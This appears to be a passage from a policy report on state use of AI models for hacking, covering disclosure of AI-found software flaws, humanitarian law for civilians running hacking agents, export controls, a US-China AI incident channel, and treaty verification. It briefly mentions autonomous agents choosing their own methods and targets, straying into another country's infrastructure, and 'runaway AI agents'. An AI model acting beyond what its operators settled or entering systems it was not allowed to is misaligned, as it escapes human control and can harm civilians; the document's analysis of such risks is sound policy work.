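Presidents can also change the rules without a new law. Fair Observer notes that members of Congress proposed a bill in 2019 to let companies take limited defensive measures outside their own networks. The bill never passed, but the August memorandum lets companies go further than it would have against foreign criminals, though only under federal direction.

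### Thousands of flaws and one review board

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which decides whether the government discloses a flaw or keeps it secret, was designed to handle few flaws. Its board made about 43 decisions in fiscal 2023, assuming the government disclosed 90 percent of the flaws that year, as officials usually claim. At that pace, the board would need more than six years to consider the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos. The board also reconsiders kept flaws each year. If agencies submitted 5,000 flaws and the board kept a tenth, it would have 500 to reconsider the following year, in addition to any new submissions.

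A model also produces many candidate flaws that nobody has confirmed. The charter covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known, but it is not obvious when an unconfirmed candidate counts as discovered. An agency could leave thousands of candidates untested and test one only when it needed a way into the affected product. It might then hold many usable flaws while submitting very few.

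Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of the NSA, warned in April of a coming argument over whether to disclose flaws found by AI or keep them for offensive use, according to *IC Technology & Surveillance* (2026), an unsigned news digest.

Melissa Hathaway, who worked on cyber policy for Presidents Bush and Obama, argues for more disclosure in an article whose summary Schneier (2026) reprints in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. She says that AI is exposing decades of careless programming, and that governments, software makers and infrastructure operators should coordinate disclosure and repair before adversaries use the flaws. She also wants investment in automated repair.

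The process gives this view some support, because the board has to consider how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw. As rivals get similar models, the board will less often have good reason to judge this unlikely.

The best-known reply from the intelligence side is still Richard Ledgett's argument that disclosing flaws would be "unilateral disarmament", since Russia and China would not disclose theirs in return. Supporters of offensive work now want more AI. Four days before the Mythos announcement, Uren (2026) argued in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* that the NSA and Cyber Command need models from every American laboratory, since nobody knows which one will lead next.

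The agencies could add that disclosure does less good when flaws are reported faster than anyone can handle them. MITRE, which helps run the main public catalogue of flaws, and Linux creator Linus Torvalds have both said they cannot handle the volume of reports, according to CyberScoop's *Zero days, zero order*. Each patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. CISA has considered giving federal agencies three days instead of three weeks to patch flaws under active attack, according to Lawfare, but many private owners will never patch that quickly.

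The overload is a good reason not to send maintainers thousands of bare reports, but keeping the flaws secret is a poor alternative, because secret flaws do not get fixed either. An agency that can afford to run Mythos can have it write a patch and a test for each flaw, and pay someone to check them before it sends anything to the maintainer.

The board could also require agencies to disclose all flaws in certain products, such as hospital equipment and widely used open-source programs, unless they win an exception, rather than judging every flaw separately. Each exception could expire after six months, so that agencies would need a new decision to keep a flaw secret. The agencies would lose some access, and they would probably seek exceptions for the most valuable flaws. Congress would have to put the rule into law to make it last. A 2017 bill, the PATCH Act, would have given the board a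 legal basis, but it did not pass.

### What international law covers

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave online. Under the norms, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools, and should encourage people to report flaws responsibly. On 23 December 2015, the same day hackers cut the power to part of Ukraine, the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms.

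The norms don't ban spying, and the norm on infrastructure covers only damage. An intelligence service that enters a power company's network and changes nothing has not clearly broken that norm, though American officials accuse China of doing this. The norm on reporting flaws encourages disclosure but doesn't forbid a government to keep a flaw secret.

In an armed conflict, binding law prohibits armies from attacking civilians except while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) examines what this means when civilians use AI to hack, using a test that the International Committee of the Red Cross published in 2009. The test is not binding, but governments and lawyers take it seriously.

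A civilian takes a direct part in hostilities if their act is likely to cause enough harm, causes it directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. An act is direct if it causes the harm in a single step or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation. In the ICRC's example of a drone strike, the person who marks the target takes part as fully as the person who fires. Scientific research and weapons production do not count, even if the harm could not have happened without them.

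Applied to people who work with hacking models, the test would give roughly these results:

| Person | Direct part in the fighting? |
|---|---|
| Researcher who trains a general model | No, this counts as research |
| Engineer who adapts the model for one planned attack | Probably, as an integral part of it |
| Volunteer who approves each step an agent takes | Yes |
| Volunteer who gives agents a broad goal and walks away | Disputed |

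If Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA in wartime, their legal position would therefore depend on unpublished details. The test also applies only to people. A data centre that runs attacks for an army can become a lawful target because of that use, and a strike on it could kill civilian staff whom it would be unlawful to target directly.

Saito and colleagues are most interested in the last row. Once the volunteer has left, the agents choose the methods and perhaps the targets, so the volunteer's actions do not cause the harm in one step. There is also no other person whose conduct could make it a joint operation. The volunteer would then fall into the same category as a scientist or a factory worker, which can hardly be what the ICRC intended.

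People who lay mines also walk away, yet the ICRC treats them as direct participants in hostilities. Saito and colleagues distinguish them from operators of AI systems because a person who lays a mine has already settled what it will do. They propose measuring how much of an AI system's behavior the operator settled before launching it, and find that none of the technical governance tools they examined record this. The distinction may matter little to a soldier under attack, but if an agent damaged a hospital, such a record could help show whether anyone had ordered it to.

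The war in Ukraine suggests that the law does little to restrain civilian hackers. The IT Army of Ukraine, which the government called for in February 2022, gained about 300,000 subscribers within weeks. Its targets included Russian banks and online pharmacies. The ICRC published eight rules for such volunteers in 2023, but nobody can enforce them.

### Controls on selling hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states to control exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members extended it to cover systems for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software". Security researchers complained that this could stop them from sharing information about flaws across borders, and in 2017 the members exempted the disclosure of flaws and work on responding to attacks.

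The controls cover sales to foreigners, so they do not affect what a government does with its own tools. China is not a member, and Russia, which is, can block changes because members decide by consensus. The rules also fit AI badly. They apply to products specially designed for intrusion, which a general-purpose model is not, and they exempt software that anyone can freely obtain, which seems to include open-weight models and the free copies of ARTEX.

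The US government acted alone, and much faster, in June, when its export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, called this the first government recall of a deployed frontier cyber model. Such a recall cannot remove copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Critics disagree about whether the executive order issued the same month went too far or not far enough. It invites companies to submit new models for up to 30 days of government testing before release, and proposes a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* calls the review voluntary and weaker than planned, at a time when China is copying American models on an industrial scale. Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) describes the order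 as an expansion of state control and argues that the government's existing scheme for sharing threat information has never worked well. Neither criticism addresses the possibility that testing could give the government's own hackers an early look at new models.

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to address the growing market in commercial spyware, exploits and hackers for hire. In 2025 more than 20 states supported a voluntary code of practice, under which governments should oversee their own use of such tools and choose suppliers carefully. China, Russia and Israel did not sign up at the start, and several of the best-known spyware companies are based in Israel. Governments may still buy hacking tools for lawful purposes under the code, so a state could follow it and use a commercial AI model to spy on a foreign ministry.

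### The US–China channel

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a channel for incidents involving AI and a further meeting by November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other.

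The channel could be most useful if an AI agent strayed into the other country's infrastructure, because one government could at least quickly tell the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it is unclear how either government would currently assure the other of this.

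A hotline only helps if the other side answers and believes the message. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The United States and Russia set up a hotline for cyber incidents in 2013. The Obama administration used it in 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the election, but Russian hackers had already stolen and leaked the Democrats' emails.

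Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a person (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

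The officials' dialogue was a separate event. The two governments had confirmed it for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, a caption to Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, still described it as due that month. Both accounts predate the scheduled date, so neither shows whether the dialogue took place.

No announcement before the November US-China AI dialogue put either government's own hacking on the agenda. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release and keep human judgement in command. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested three subjects: common categories of risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider role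 for other countries. Journalists listed hacking of infrastructure among the shared worries, but that could mean hacking by criminals or runaway AI agents.

Even if both governments keep to Bessent's version, it would allow most of the operations described so far, because copying a ministry's email is not a major military operation and a human was "involved" in the Vapor Panda attacks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

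According to Frudd, Bessent said in the same interview that any AI attack "comes from" Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. His claim about Chinese models is wrong, since the GTG-1002 hackers used Claude and OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. A broader agreement is unlikely because a government that thinks its lead protects it will not readily accept limits that might reduce that lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

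### Why a treaty would be hard to check

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. It expired in February 2026. Inspectors could visit a base and count warheads. An inspector looking for offensive AI would have a much harder job:

| | Long-range missiles | AI models used for hacking |
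|---|---|---|
| Visible to satellites | Silos and submarines in port | Only large data centres, whatever their purpose |
| Making another | Months in a factory | Copying a file |
| Defensive use of the same object | Mostly deterrence | Finding flaws in order to fix them |
| What an inspector would learn | Numbers and locations | Secret flaws, targets and perhaps the model itself |

At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, so an ordinary large hard drive can hold several copies. Running the model takes expensive computers, but a bank or a university might own the same kind.

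An agreement between China and the United States to use their best models only for defence would be hard to verify. An American inspector in Beijing would find a model searching software for flaws, which both attackers and defenders do. To learn what happened to the flaws, she would have to read the records of the model's work, and an honest Chinese service would then be revealing weaknesses in its own networks. A dishonest one could show her one copy of the model and hide another in a different building.

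Training a frontier model is easier to detect than using one for hacking, because training needs a great deal of electricity and many advanced chips in one place. Governments could more plausibly verify a limit on training, but it would restrict AI for medicine and office software as much as AI for hacking, and it would not affect existing models.

States can instead watch for the effects of hacking, which does not require inspections. In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its own companies. The next year the security company FireEye found that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, although the decline had started before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. This narrow promise may have worked for a while because victims could notice when hackers broke it.

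### Hospitals and nuclear command

Hospitals are the easiest targets to put off limits. The law of war already protects them, attacking one brings little military advantage, and an attack is hard to hide. The ICRC has been working on a digital emblem, the equivalent of a red cross on a roof, to mark hospitals' computer systems. An agency could instruct its AI agents to leave any network that carries the emblem. But the emblem would also show criminals which systems belong to hospitals, so it would protect only against attackers who want to obey the law.

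A ban on targeting hospitals would not have stopped WannaCry, which spread to English hospitals because they ran the same unpatched software as the other victims. States would also have to agree not to release code that spreads by itself without limits. Russia's experience with NotPetya, which also hit Russian companies, gives even an aggressive state a reason to agree.

Longer lists are harder to defend. In June 2021 President Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of American infrastructure that should be off limits, including energy, water and food. Together they cover much of the economy. An army that expects to fight will want to keep access to some of the same kinds of infrastructure in the other country, and it may regard an electricity grid that powers an air base as a legitimate target.

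Nuclear command systems are the most important case. A government that found an intruder in the network it uses to order a launch might strike first, fearing that it was about to lose the ability to retaliate. Rival states would both be safer if neither entered the other's systems. In 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in writing, but that commitment does not stop either state from hacking the other's command systems. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reported that Trump, Xi and Putin declared in Shenzhen in November 2026 that a nuclear war "must never be fought". Their only agreement on reducing nuclear risks was to keep talking.

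A ban on breaking into the systems that nuclear forces use would be difficult to define. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment has pointed out that some satellites and communications serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack meant to blind an army could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Intelligence services also badly want to know what a rival's nuclear forces are doing, and governments will not publish a list of the networks to avoid.

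Even without a treaty or inspectors, each government could still forbid its AI agents to enter any system the agents have reason to think is part of nuclear command, and require a person to approve every step near one. An agent might not recognise such a system until it was inside, so the order would have to require it to stop and report as soon as it suspected where it was.
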